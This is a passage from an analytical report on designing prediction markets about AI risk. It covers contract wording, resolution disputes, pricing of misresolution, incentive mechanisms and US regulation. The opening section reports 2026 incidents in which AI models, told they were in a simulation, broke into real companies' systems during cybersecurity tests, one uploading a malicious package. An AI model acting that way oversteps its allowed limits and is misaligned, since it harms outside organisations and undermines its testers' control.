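Events that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are a good test of this draft. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies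 in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

These events probably fell far short of 100 deaths or $1 billion, so if the incident contract had been trading throughout 2026, the panel would probably have paid nobody yet. But if one of the break-ins had shut down a payment network and cost $1.2 billion, traders on both sides of the contract would have had good arguments about whether it should pay.

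Traders would probably have disputed the phrase "outside its operator's instructions" first. A No trader could argue that the models were following instructions, since they were working on tasks their testers had set. A Yes trader would reply that the testers had only meant simulated targets. The word "causes" is no clearer, because the break-ins required a human mistake as well as the models' actions. If four break-ins had cost $300 million each, the payout would have depended on whether they counted as one "incident" or four. And if a stranger had installed the malicious package and lost money, traders would have disputed whether that loss was "direct".

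The draft therefore needs four more definitions:

- A system acts outside its instructions if it harms people or property that its operator did not mean it to affect, including when the operator was mistaken about where the system was running.
- A system causes a loss if the loss would not have occurred without its actions, even if human error also contributed.
- Actions by copies of one model count as a single incident if they happen within 30 days and result from the same fault.
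- Direct losses include theft, repairs and interrupted business, wherever in the world they occur, but exclude falls in share prices.

The choice of definition also changes what the price means. The first definition covers accidents in testing, which some sponsors might want to exclude. A sponsor who mostly wants warning of AI systems escaping control might instead drop the threshold and pay on any unauthorized entry into an outside organization's computers. The 2026 disclosures would have settled that contract as Yes, and a new one running to the end of 2029 would probably trade close to $1. The versions with and without the threshold could trade at 5 cents and 95 cents under the same title about "a serious AI incident."

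### When the developer holds the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies whose models were involved. For example, Anthropic reported finding no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and a panel would have had little way to check this independently. A developer can also influence the payout by choosing when to disclose an incident. If it discovers one in May 2030 and says nothing until July, the market resolves No under the draft wording.

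The price is therefore a forecast that an incident will happen and that someone will prove it in time. If traders expect 60% of qualifying incidents to become public before the evidence deadline, a 5-cent price implies an 8.3% chance of an incident. If a new disclosure law raised that share to 90%, the price would rise to 7.5 cents even though incidents were no more likely.

Incidents with 100 deaths are hard to hide, so this problem is worse for smaller incidents. It also affects evidence about causes more than evidence about damage. The public would know that a payment network had failed but might never learn that an AI system was responsible. Victims, insurers and outside testers can supply some of the missing evidence. For example, UK government testers reported an incident, separate from Anthropic's four, that involved a Claude model.

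The fallback clause should give a developer's admissions more weight than its denials. A company that admits its model caused a disaster is speaking against its own interest, so its admission can be enough to establish that the model was the cause. Its denial should count only if it gives the panel logs that an outside expert can examine. Before trading opens, the sponsor could also ask developers to agree to preserve and share such logs. A separate problem is that staff who see the logs early could trade on them.

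### Announcements and leaderboards

Contracts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, show how wording can change the question being forecast. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI, as reproduced by the data site Struct, resolves Yes if the company or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. Kalshi's AGI contract also depends on an announcement by OpenAI. But OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, or claim to have built it when most researchers disagree.

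Yes traded at about 12 or 13 cents on Polymarket in June 2026. A sponsor might learn little about capability from that price. Suppose traders gave OpenAI a 10% chance of building AGI by the deadline, a 50% chance of announcing it if it did, and an 8% chance of announcing it if it did not. Yes would then be worth 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 8% = 12.2 cents, of which 7.2 cents would come from unfounded announcements. The price is a useful forecast for someone whose agreement with OpenAI depends on such a declaration. A sponsor interested in capability would have to specify tasks, conditions and an outside tester.

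Contracts on the "best AI model" have more precise rules but equally misleading titles. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays according to one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences between pairs of answers. The judge checks the text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026, with "style control" (an adjustment for how answers are presented) switched off. If two models share a rank, the one with the higher unrounded score wins. If those scores are also equal, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI. If the site is down, the judge waits until it returns.

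These rules leave little room for dispute, but they reward a model for appealing to the site's users, which depends partly on presentation. A model that its developer has not released cannot win, even if it is more capable. The weakest clause resolves the contract by "another resolution source" if the leaderboard permanently disappears, but doesn't specify which source. Anyone able to rig the leaderboard could also decide the payout.

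### When a benchmark stops working

That last clause deserves more attention than drafters usually give it, because AI benchmarks often stop being useful before a long contract ends. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), this was because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

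Suppose a contract pays if any model scores 95% on that benchmark by the end of 2027. If companies stop reporting their scores, the judge may have no data to resolve it. If they keep reporting, a high score may reflect memorization more than skill, and a model that solved every problem correctly might still score below 95% because of the faulty tests. Traders would have to forecast the effects of the benchmark's flaws as well as AI progress.

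Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, has also changed, as its makers have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. A month earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in Artificial Analysis's own test, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. If a contract paid at 70% "on Humanity's Last Exam", traders could disagree about whether it had been settled, because the wording doesn't specify the version, whether tools are allowed, or whether a developer's own figure counts.

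A benchmark contract should therefore fix all three, and a copy of the questions should be archived. The sponsor can then set aside money for an independent laboratory to run the archived version if nobody else does. This solves missing scores but not leaked questions. If the benchmark's makers withdraw it because of leaks or faulty grading, the rules could have Yes pay its average price over the 30 days before the withdrawal. Switching to a successor that the contract didn't specify is riskier, because the same model can score quite differently on it.

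### Exchange staff and token holders as judges

Even precise rules need somebody to apply them. On Kalshi, employees compare the contract's terms with the named source after the contract expires. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* says this can take from one hour to more than twelve. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* says that a board committee, the Outcome Review Committee, can make binding decisions in ambiguous or disputed cases, and that traders have no independent appeal or formal arbitration. Kalshi's rulebook does contain a chapter on arbitration, but Kalshi's staff and board still make the initial decisions.

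This works well for an inflation figure or a football score. Determining whether an AI system's actions caused a bank failure would take time and technical knowledge that exchange staff may not have. An exchange also has a commercial interest in settling quickly and annoying as few customers as possible, so splitting the dollar, as in the Super Bowl case, can look attractive.

Polymarket mostly uses UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed outcomes. According to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, usually $750. Anyone may challenge the answer within two hours by posting a bond of the same amount. If nobody does, the answer is final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus about $5. A challenge sends the question to a vote among holders who have staked tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit some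 of their stake to the winners. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* examined a more recent version, in which an authorized account settles unchallenged proposals and the bond and challenge period can vary.

The unchallenged route depends on someone paying attention. A trader who stands to make $100,000 from a false Yes and risks a $750 bond profits on average if the chance that nobody notices for two hours is above about 0.75%. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* uses the same steps to explain how a baseball market between the Astros and the Dodgers resolved wrongly. Many more people would watch a contract about a $1 billion disaster, but a larger bond and a week for challenges would still add protection with little downside.

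Voters gain by joining the majority, so voting relies on each voter expecting the others to choose the true answer. The truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on. Token holders also want UMA to keep its reputation, since their tokens lose value if people stop trusting it. But a voter who expects the others to choose a wrong answer does better by choosing it too.

Something close to this happened in a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the US. Voters had rejected a claim based on an apparent agreement in February. Astral Codex Ten reports that holders of Yes tried again in March, while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket then saw which way the vote was going and changed its recommendation to Yes, which received 99% of the final vote.

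Voting power can also be concentrated. According to Dina, nine holders controlled half of it during the dispute over peace with Iran. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate the resolution process. These cases come from a very large number of contracts. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, and regards the mineral deal as the only real breakdown among the rule disputes it lists. That is reassuring about routine questions, but the incident contract is likely to resemble the disputed minority, with technical evidence, a loosely defined cause and a lot of money on both sides.

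### The question's author or an appointed panel

On Manifold, a play-money platform, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it. Authors know what they meant, and they can clarify the rules when a trader points out a gap. The arrangement also costs nothing. But the author may hold a position in the market, make a careless decision, or lose interest before a long-running question resolves.

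A sponsor who judged the incident contract would also have a conflict of interest, and even an honest decision would look suspicious. After a suspected incident, a Yes ruling could cost the sponsor about $30,000, its maximum loss, while a No ruling would earn it a profit from the traders who had bought Yes.

An appointed panel avoids the sponsor's conflict of interest if its members hold no contracts and receive the same fee whichever way they rule. For the incident contract, the three members might be an industrial accident investigator, a judge or arbitrator, and a computer security researcher. The sponsor should place their fees in escrow, name substitutes, and give up the power to replace anyone after trading opens. The panel would publish a draft ruling, give traders two weeks to point out errors, and then make the decision final.

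Panels are slower and more expensive than the other options. Independent panelists are also hard to find, because many people who understand AI incidents have worked for AI companies or hope to. Still, the incident contract would need at most one serious investigation. If nothing resembling an incident has happened by mid-2030, the panel can settle the contract in an afternoon.

A panel can also work with the other systems. The rules of a Kalshi or Polymarket contract could name the panel's published decision as the primary source, if the exchange agreed. Exchange staff or token holders would then only have to check what the panel had decided.

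### How expected mistakes change the price

Traders price in the judge's errors as well as the event. Suppose an event has probability p, and the judge has a chance e of reaching the wrong answer, whatever the right one is. Ignoring time and trading costs, a Yes contract is worth

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With p at 5% and e at 2%, real incidents contribute 4.9 cents and mistaken Yes rulings contribute 1.9 cents, so Yes should trade at 6.8 cents, more than a third above the true probability. Conversely, a price of 5 cents would imply a true probability of about 3.1%.

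| True probability | Price with 2% misresolution |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0¢ |
| 1% | 3.0¢ |
| 5% | 6.8¢ |
| 50% | 50¢ |

At a probability of 50%, the two kinds of error cancel, so the same judge could be good enough for an election and inadequate for a rare disaster. The sponsor also loses money to traders who forecast the judge's mistakes. If the incident contract opened at 5 cents and these traders moved it to 6.8, the market maker would lose about $31 on average.

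When an event is rare, mistaken Yes rulings can distort the price more than missed incidents do. A judge who recognized every real incident but wrongly ruled Yes in 2% of the other cases would raise the price by 1.9 cents, while one who never wrongly ruled Yes but missed a fifth of real incidents would lower it by 1 cent. A sponsor who wants an accurate price for a rare event should therefore require strong proof for a Yes ruling, even if the panel then misses some real incidents. The mineral-deal and Myrnohrad contracts both wrongly paid Yes.

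Splitting the dollar in unclear cases can also push the value of a Yes share below the probability of an incident. If half of all real incidents ended in a freeze that paid Yes holders 26 cents, as in the Super Bowl contract, and the judge made no other errors, a Yes share on a 5% risk would be worth only about 3.2 cents instead of 5.

### Resolving a market without an observed outcome

No panel can settle some of the questions sponsors most want to ask, such as whether a pause in AI training made a catastrophe in 2050 less likely. Several mechanisms are designed to pay forecasters even if nobody ever learns the answer.

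*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecast as a stand-in for the truth. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and replace the current one. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns a score based on how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. In a version with contracts, a Yes contract pays the final probability in dollars instead of $1 or nothing.

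With b at $10,000, someone who moved the forecast from 5% to 10% would earn about $356 if the final forecast was 12%, and would lose about $167 if it was 5%. This person could mislead the last forecaster, who can see the earlier forecasts. The flat fee at the end addresses this because everyone who earns a score knows that a certain number of people will still report after them, each with private evidence, so one false report should have little influence on the final forecast.

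Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes rational, risk-neutral forecasters who start from the same prior beliefs and whose evidence distinguishes between the possible answers. It also assumes that, given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. The number of later forecasters required depends heavily on how good that evidence is. If each person's signal is right 70% of the time, a bound in the paper guarantees that 45 later forecasters will keep the pull on an earlier forecaster's report below one percentage point. If the signals are right only 55% of the time, the same guarantee requires 461.

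Independent evidence is hard to get from people forecasting AI risk, because they mostly read the same papers and company reports. If they share a mistake, the final forecast will contain it and they will be rewarded for making it. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to repeat the opening forecast, although this earns a score of zero and honest forecasting earns more. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more skeptical and compares such a market to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It also discounts a study in which researchers settled a market on scientific replications at its final prices, because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their winnings. Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests, and until someone runs them, sponsors can rely only on the theorem.

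Reciprocal scoring is a simpler related method. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and members of each earn more the closer they come to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to be well informed and sincere, the best guess at its median is usually one's own estimate of the truth. This no longer holds for people with important private information, whom a sponsor would most like to hear from. An engineer who has seen a secret near miss and privately puts the risk at 30% can expect to earn more by reporting 5% if the other group is likely to say 5%. Srinivasan and colleagues note that paying people to agree brings out only common knowledge, and that tests of mechanisms in this family have given mixed results.

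*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that pays for evidence as well as forecasts. It uses the LMSR, but the liquidity parameter b falls as good evidence accumulates, and whoever supplies the evidence receives part of the money this saves. The payment is largest when the price is near 50 cents. If a document reduced b from $10,000 to $9,500, its contributor would expect to receive about $347 at a price of 50 cents and about $99 at 5 cents, without having to bet on either side.

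The market can also resolve from the evidence alone. After a set number of items has arrived, a lottery picks the answer, and the answer that more items support has better odds. The randomness discourages traders from withholding inconvenient evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove that the designer can make the gain from withholding as small as desired by making the lottery random enough, regardless of what other traders do.

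Securing that honesty makes the lottery less likely to pick the answer with more evidence behind it. Suppose the largest contributor holds 5% of all the evidence, and the designer wants withholding it to change the probability of either answer by at most 2.5 percentage points. Under their bound, the lottery would have to be so random that an answer with 90% of the evidence behind it would win only 69% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that a sponsor can ignore the lottery's result and look directly at the evidence, which traders still had reason to submit in full.

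The proof also assumes that traders already have their evidence at no cost and cannot fabricate it. To catch fabrications, Hossain and colleagues propose having a language model check each item and letting traders stake money on a challenge. They accept that this model is a central point of failure and that a real-money version would need much more work. A sponsor might have a further reason not to leave the verdict to an AI system when the question is whether such systems are dangerous.

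Such a market is more promising when an outside judge decides the outcome. In the model, traders then do strictly best by submitting all their evidence, and a forged document can waste the sponsor's money but does not directly change who wins. For the incident contract, the sponsor could pay traders for logs, victims' statements and technical analyses as they arrive, and leave the ruling to the panel.

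## Choosing between real money, play money and prizes

After writing the resolution rules, a sponsor has to decide what traders will play for. Traders risk dollars or a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar on Kalshi and Polymarket, and a play currency on Manifold. A sponsor can also run a contest and pay prizes. The choice affects who takes part, how much work they put in and, in the United States, whether the contract is legal.

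### AI contracts that already trade

AI questions attract plenty of real money when they resolve soon. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january* gives a total of $29.0 million for a set of 25 Polymarket contracts that resolved at the end of January 2026. The contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026 has attracted far less, according to figures Struct recorded in June.

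| Polymarket contract | Volume |
|---|---|
| Best AI model at the end of January 2026 (25 contracts) | $29.0 million |
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | $1.82 million |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 by 15 June 2026 | $225,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | $78,000 |

Consumers traded a record $30.8 billion on prediction markets in November 2026, according to an analyst's figure in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026).

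The AGI contract had 504 traders, but few were active. The latest 25 entries in its trading record went back six days and totaled less than $280, and the largest was $104. In late 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket traders put the chance of an announcement during 2026 at 11% to 15%. By mid-June nearly half the year had passed without one, so a 13% chance spread evenly over the year should have fallen to about 7%, but Yes still cost 12 or 13 cents. Traders may have thought an announcement was becoming more likely, or perhaps nobody had bothered to sell.

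A distant deadline doesn't fully explain the thin trading. Polymarket's contract on xAI having the best model at the end of December 2026 had $35,100 of liquidity in July, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, while the AGI contract, which expires the same day, had $9,139 in June. The leaderboard question comes back every month, which probably helps it keep regular traders.

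High volume does not guarantee an informative price. In January, $7.5 million of the $29.0 million traded was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, whose contract ended at 0.0%. Some of those traders may have been buying No at 99 cents or more to earn the remaining cent or less.

On Manifold, traders thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, and in two separate markets they made Google DeepMind the favorite to build it first. A real-money exchange would struggle to settle either question.

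### How far $135 moves a price

Total liquidity figures can include offers far from the current price, so a sponsor should look at the order book itself. The offers below are from a data aggregator's June 2026 snapshot of Kalshi's contract on AGI being announced before 2027, so the numbers are less certain than Kalshi's own would be.

| Price of Yes | Contracts for sale | Cost of buying them all | Running total |
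|---|---|---|---|
| 16¢ | 329 | $52.64 | $52.64 |
| 17¢ | 220 | $37.40 | $90.04 |
| 18¢ | 220 | $39.60 | $129.64 |
| 20¢ | 26 | $5.20 | $134.84 |
| 23¢ | 520 | | |

Buying every contract offered below 23 cents would cost $135, ignoring fees, or $795 if the aggregator listed sizes in dollars instead of contracts. On the incident contract, with b at $10,000, moving the price from 16 to 23 cents would cost about $870.

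Traders also earn little from research when the order book is thin. Suppose an analyst discovers that the true chance is 23%. The 795 contracts on sale below that price have a total expected value of about $183, so the analyst expects to make $48 by buying them all. Other sellers might then post new offers at the old prices, but they might also suspect that the buyer has new information.

The jump to 23 cents would raise the lowest price offered by sellers but leave the highest price offered by buyers unchanged, so it would not mean that traders' beliefs had moved by seven points. If the highest buying offer was 12 cents, the midpoint between the two prices would rise from 14 to 17.5 cents. A sponsor who publishes a forecast from such a market should give both prices and the number of contracts available at each.

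### Does real money improve forecasts?

The best-known comparison of real-money and play-money markets is by Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*. They compared prices on TradeSports, where people bet real money, with prices on NewsFutures, where people bet play money, for 208 professional American football games in the 2003 season. The play-money prices were as accurate as the real-money ones, and both markets did better than nearly all the individuals in a forecasting contest on the same games.

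Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects might have canceled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but play money may combine it better, because the only way to become rich in play money is to have forecast well. If a price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, a play-money price gives most weight to people with a good record, rather than to whoever arrives with the most money, as a real-money price does.

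Football is an easy test for play money, since fans follow it for pleasure and newspapers publish injuries, results and betting odds. *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) compared the same two platforms on a wider range of questions and found real money significantly more accurate outside sports. For the incident contract, much of the useful evidence is inside companies or in technical reports that few people read for pleasure. Play money should be good at collecting opinions people already hold, but it gives them little reason to spend a month forming better ones.

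A sponsor can't assume that real money would buy that month of work, either. The analyst with $48 to gain from the AGI contract has a weaker motive than a Manifold user who wants to be first on a leaderboard. Real money motivates research only if traders can win enough of it, and on a thinly traded contract that amount depends on the subsidy.

### What happened to Manifold's currency

Manifold's play currency, mana, has never been purely play money. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) describe users as having mixed motives, since they can donate winnings to charity and also compete on leaderboards and personal statistics. Manifold had around 10,000 active users when Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shifted prices in 817 of its markets for an experiment. Its community was small compared with Kalshi's, but it hosted more markets than any other prediction site.

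In 2024 Manifold cut the charity value of mana from $1 per 100 mana to $1 per 1,000, and users rushed to donate before the old rate ended. This matters for forecasts because anyone who cared mostly about the charity would sell their contracts, even if they were certain of being right. Suppose a user had 100,000 mana in No contracts priced at 95%, on a question that resolves in 2029. If they sold before the change, they could give $1,000 to charity. If they waited and won, they would have about 105,000 mana, worth $105.

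The sale would raise the price of Yes without any news about AI. Long-dated questions are most vulnerable to this because they offer small gains and the platform may change its rules again before they resolve. A sponsor who uses a play currency until 2029 depends on the company's policy as well as its users' judgment.

In 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a second currency that users could redeem one to one for US dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment on these markets and obtained broadly similar results, so cash did not obviously change traders' behavior much. Manifold closed the markets in 2025 and went back to play money.

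### Why a prize for the top scorer distorts forecasts

Adding prizes to play money gives forecasters a financial motive, apparently at low cost. But if only the best score wins, contestants care more about getting a different score from everyone else than about getting a good one.

Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated disasters, each with a 5% chance of happening, and the sponsor pays $1,000 for the best total Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better). If everyone honestly reports 5%, they tie and get $10 each. If one contestant instead reports 0% for every disaster, that person scores worst if even one happens, but has a 59.9% chance that none will and of winning the whole prize. Reporting zero is therefore worth about $599 on average, even though it is a slightly worse forecast.

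Other contestants will notice, and many will report zero too. A contestant can then improve their chance of winning by exaggerating the risks. If everyone else reports zero, someone who reports 10% for everything wins whenever at least one disaster happens, which has a 40% chance. The sponsor ends up with many forecasts at zero and various exaggerated ones, and their average has no clear meaning.

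Trading contests can also distort prices. A player with 1,000 points who needs 10,000 to reach the top of the leaderboard gains nothing from careful bets that add 5%. If the player instead puts everything on Yes at 5 cents, there is a small chance of ending with 20,000 points. The same bet at 8 cents would still return 12,500 if it won, so the player may buy at that price despite believing the probability is only 5%. Several such players could keep the price of a rare disaster too high.

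SciCast rewarded its top 15 forecasters, a milder version of the same scheme that still gave a forecaster in twentieth place a reason to gamble. Splitting a prize among more winners helps, but people just below any cutoff have little to lose by gambling.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use a lottery to remove the distortion. Each contestant's chance of winning starts at one in n, where n is the number of contestants. It then rises or falls in proportion to how far their score is above or below the average of the others:

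chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and one minus the average Brier score is suitable. Because a contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with their own score, an honest forecast maximizes both their expected score and their expected prize.

The lottery also has a drawback when events are rare, because careful work then adds little to a contestant's expected winnings. In the contest above, honest forecasting is worth $10.00 on average and reporting zero is worth $9.975. Contestants have no reason to lie, but finding out whether the answer is 5% or zero gains them only 2.5 cents on average. A logarithmic score would penalize a forecast of zero much more severely, but it has no lower limit and so does not fit directly into this formula.

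A sponsor with enough money can avoid competition by paying every contestant according to a scoring rule or the dollar value of their trading profit. Such payments are less exciting to advertise than a large prize, and their total cost is harder to predict.

### US rules on event contracts in late 2026

Offering real-money contracts to the American public requires an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Federal law lets the agency block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that breaks any federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The law firm Cahill notes that the agency's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

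On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a replacement that does not automatically ban any of the five. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency still expects the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail. The new rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so the 2011 rule remains in force until at least February 2027.

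According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, the final rule says a contract "involves" one of these activities only if something that happens within the activity determines the payout. Touching on a sensitive subject isn't enough. In the example given in the CFTC's June proposal for the rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a contract that pays if Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one that pays according to how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would affect that amount.

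Contracts on AI capability should have little trouble with this test. A benchmark score or a company announcement is not a crime or an act of war. Training language models also doesn't fit the June proposal's definition of gaming, an activity people typically engage in for recreation or to entertain others, because companies don't train models for that purpose.

### Could an exchange list the incident contract?

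A contract on an AI catastrophe is a harder case because the catastrophe could happen in many ways. Under the June proposal, if a neutrally worded contract could pay out through terrorism, war or assassination, the CFTC would treat it as involving that activity unless the terms clearly exclude it. A contract on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro was out of office by a certain date would involve assassination, since killing him would settle it. The same contract would pass if it paid only for causes such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

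The draft incident contract pays only if an AI system acts outside its operator's instructions. This excludes a terrorist attack in which the AI system follows instructions. It does not exclude a case where a military AI system mistakes a crowd for a target and kills 100 people, or one where a terrorist's AI system gets out of control and does more damage than its user wanted. The proposal would count even a single belligerent military action as war, and it expressly treats a politically motivated cyberattack as terrorism if it causes substantial disruption.

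A sponsor could therefore add a clause excluding any incident that forms part of a military operation, a terrorist attack or a deliberate killing. If traders put the total risk at 5% and a fifth of it came from these causes, Yes would trade at 4 cents. The contract might be legal, but the sponsor would get no forecast of some of the outcomes that worry people most. The panel would also have to decide whether an attack was political, which brings back the problem of judging motives.

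A sponsor can't tell how the agency would treat ordinary crime, because the proposal's passage on multiple causes mentions terrorism, war and assassination but not other crimes. An accident that killed 100 people, for example, might lead to charges of criminal negligence. The alternative contract that pays on any unauthorized entry into an outside organization's computers looks riskier. Breaking into computers is a federal crime when a person does it intentionally, and courts haven't yet settled the legal consequences when an AI system does it on its own.

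Settling a contract on an official act might avoid some of these difficulties. In the CFTC's examples, a contract on whether the financier Bernard Madoff would be convicted of fraud does not involve crime, because the court's judgment is itself lawful. A contract on new airport screening does not involve terrorism either. An AI contract could pay if a US agency formally found, by a certain date, that an AI system had caused at least 100 deaths. Its price would partly reflect how quickly the agency acts and whether it is willing to take the political risk, and the CFTC might still object if it thought the wording merely disguised a contract on the deaths themselves.

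A market could also offer contracts on totals instead of single events. The proposal is more favorable to contracts on general crime rates over long periods than to contracts on particular crimes, because no single crime decides the payout, so nobody has much reason to commit one. Similar reasoning could apply to a contract on the number of AI-related intrusions that companies report in 2029, although that number would measure everyday harm better than catastrophe.

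Even when a contract falls within one of the five categories, the agency still considers the public interest. It weighs factors including the contract's value for hedging and for finding prices, the risk of manipulation, and the possible misuse of confidential information. An insurer of data centers might well want to hedge against an AI incident. But the June proposal's objections to terrorism contracts are similar to those that critics raise against an AI-risk market: the public lacks the relevant information, wrongdoers could buy No to create false reassurance, and payouts could encourage violence. The agency can also add similar activities to the list through another rule, so a catastrophe contract that is legal in 2027 may be illegal by 2029.

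With the exclusions added, the incident contract has a reasonable but uncertain case for a listing. An exchange can ask the CFTC for formal approval in advance, or certify that the contract complies and list it. The agency has ten days after the listing to start a review of a self-certified contract. The exchange receives written concerns by day 15 of the review and can respond by day 30, and the agency may issue an order by day 90. If it issues none, trading can continue. A sponsor should hold back most of the subsidy until the ten days have passed or, if there is a review, until it ends.

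### Federal and state regulators

Several states regard much of this trading as unlicensed gambling. The CFTC maintains that federal law gives it exclusive authority. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the agency's further attempt, in October 2026, to write that view into its rules. The CFTC's June proposal quotes a 2026 decision of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, which held that Congress created the agency to end a "patchwork of state regulations".

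Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed in two rulings the same year. It found that Kalshi's sports contracts are sports wagers, not swaps (the financial contracts that the CFTC regulates). It also found that tribes in California were likely to succeed in claiming that offering the contracts on tribal land broke federal gaming law. It sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court. Sieroty reports that Kalshi plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Kalshi's lawyer argues that the CFTC's new rule has made part of the Nevada decision moot, because the judges relied on the 2011 ban and had said their reading would apply until the agency changed it.

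AI contracts have a stronger legal basis than sports contracts because the legal definition of a swap covers events with a potential economic consequence, such as an incident that costs $1 billion. Still, some state gambling laws are very broad. New Hampshire's covers risking something of value on a future event outside one's control, which would include nearly every contract on Kalshi if federal law did not override it. The federal position could also change. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the law, and a future commission might agree. A contract that runs to the end of 2029 will outlast the current presidential term, so its rules should specify what traders receive if a court or regulator closes it early.

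### Who can trade and what the sponsor controls

Registered exchanges can admit the general public, but they must identify their customers. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that from 29 January 2027, event contracts will move to the reporting system used for futures, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities. Some AI researchers may be less willing to trade if their identities are recorded.

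A private market open only to large institutions and very wealthy individuals faces lighter rules on who can run it, but it would exclude most of the people who understand AI incidents. The public-interest test would also still apply if a registered market operator listed the contract.

A proposal that the CFTC issued on 3 December 2026 could affect sponsors who want to attract newcomers with free stakes. Gayed reports that it would restrict "risk-free" trading bonuses, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of credit cards to fund accounts. A grant to a few invited experts differs from a sign-up bonus, but the rule might still cover it, depending on the final wording.

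| Venue | What traders can win | What the sponsor can decide | What others decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Dollars | Suggested wording, its own offers to trade | Whether to list, final terms, halts, the ruling |
| Polymarket | Dollar-pegged cryptocurrency | Suggested wording, its own offers to trade | Whether to list, final terms, usually a token-holder vote on disputes |
| Manifold | Mana, standing on a leaderboard, donations | Wording, the ruling, the size of the subsidy in mana | What mana is worth, whether the site continues |
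| Sponsor's own contest | Prizes or payments by score | Questions, judge, scoring, invitations | Whether good forecasters take part |

A contest with free entry usually falls outside gambling law because entrants stake nothing. But the legal definition of a swap is so broad that it might cover cash prizes that depend on future events, so a sponsor offering them should get legal advice before announcing the contest.

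For the incident contract, the sponsor could start with a small market on Manifold, where users are good at finding flaws in a question and mistakes do little harm. The sponsor could then run a contest that pays twenty or thirty invited specialists by score, which would supply forecasts while an exchange and the CFTC consider the real-money version. If the exchange insists on weakening the definition of an incident until the price is no longer a forecast of what the sponsor wants to know, the money is better spent on the contest.

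## Choosing the trading mechanism

The choice of venue often determines the trading mechanism, since Kalshi and Polymarket use order books and Manifold uses an automated market maker. A sponsor that runs its own market can pick either. In an order book, people can withdraw their offers when they expect to lose to better-informed traders. An automated market maker has to keep offering trades, so its sponsor needs a formula that limits the sponsor's loss.

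### Deriving the LMSR

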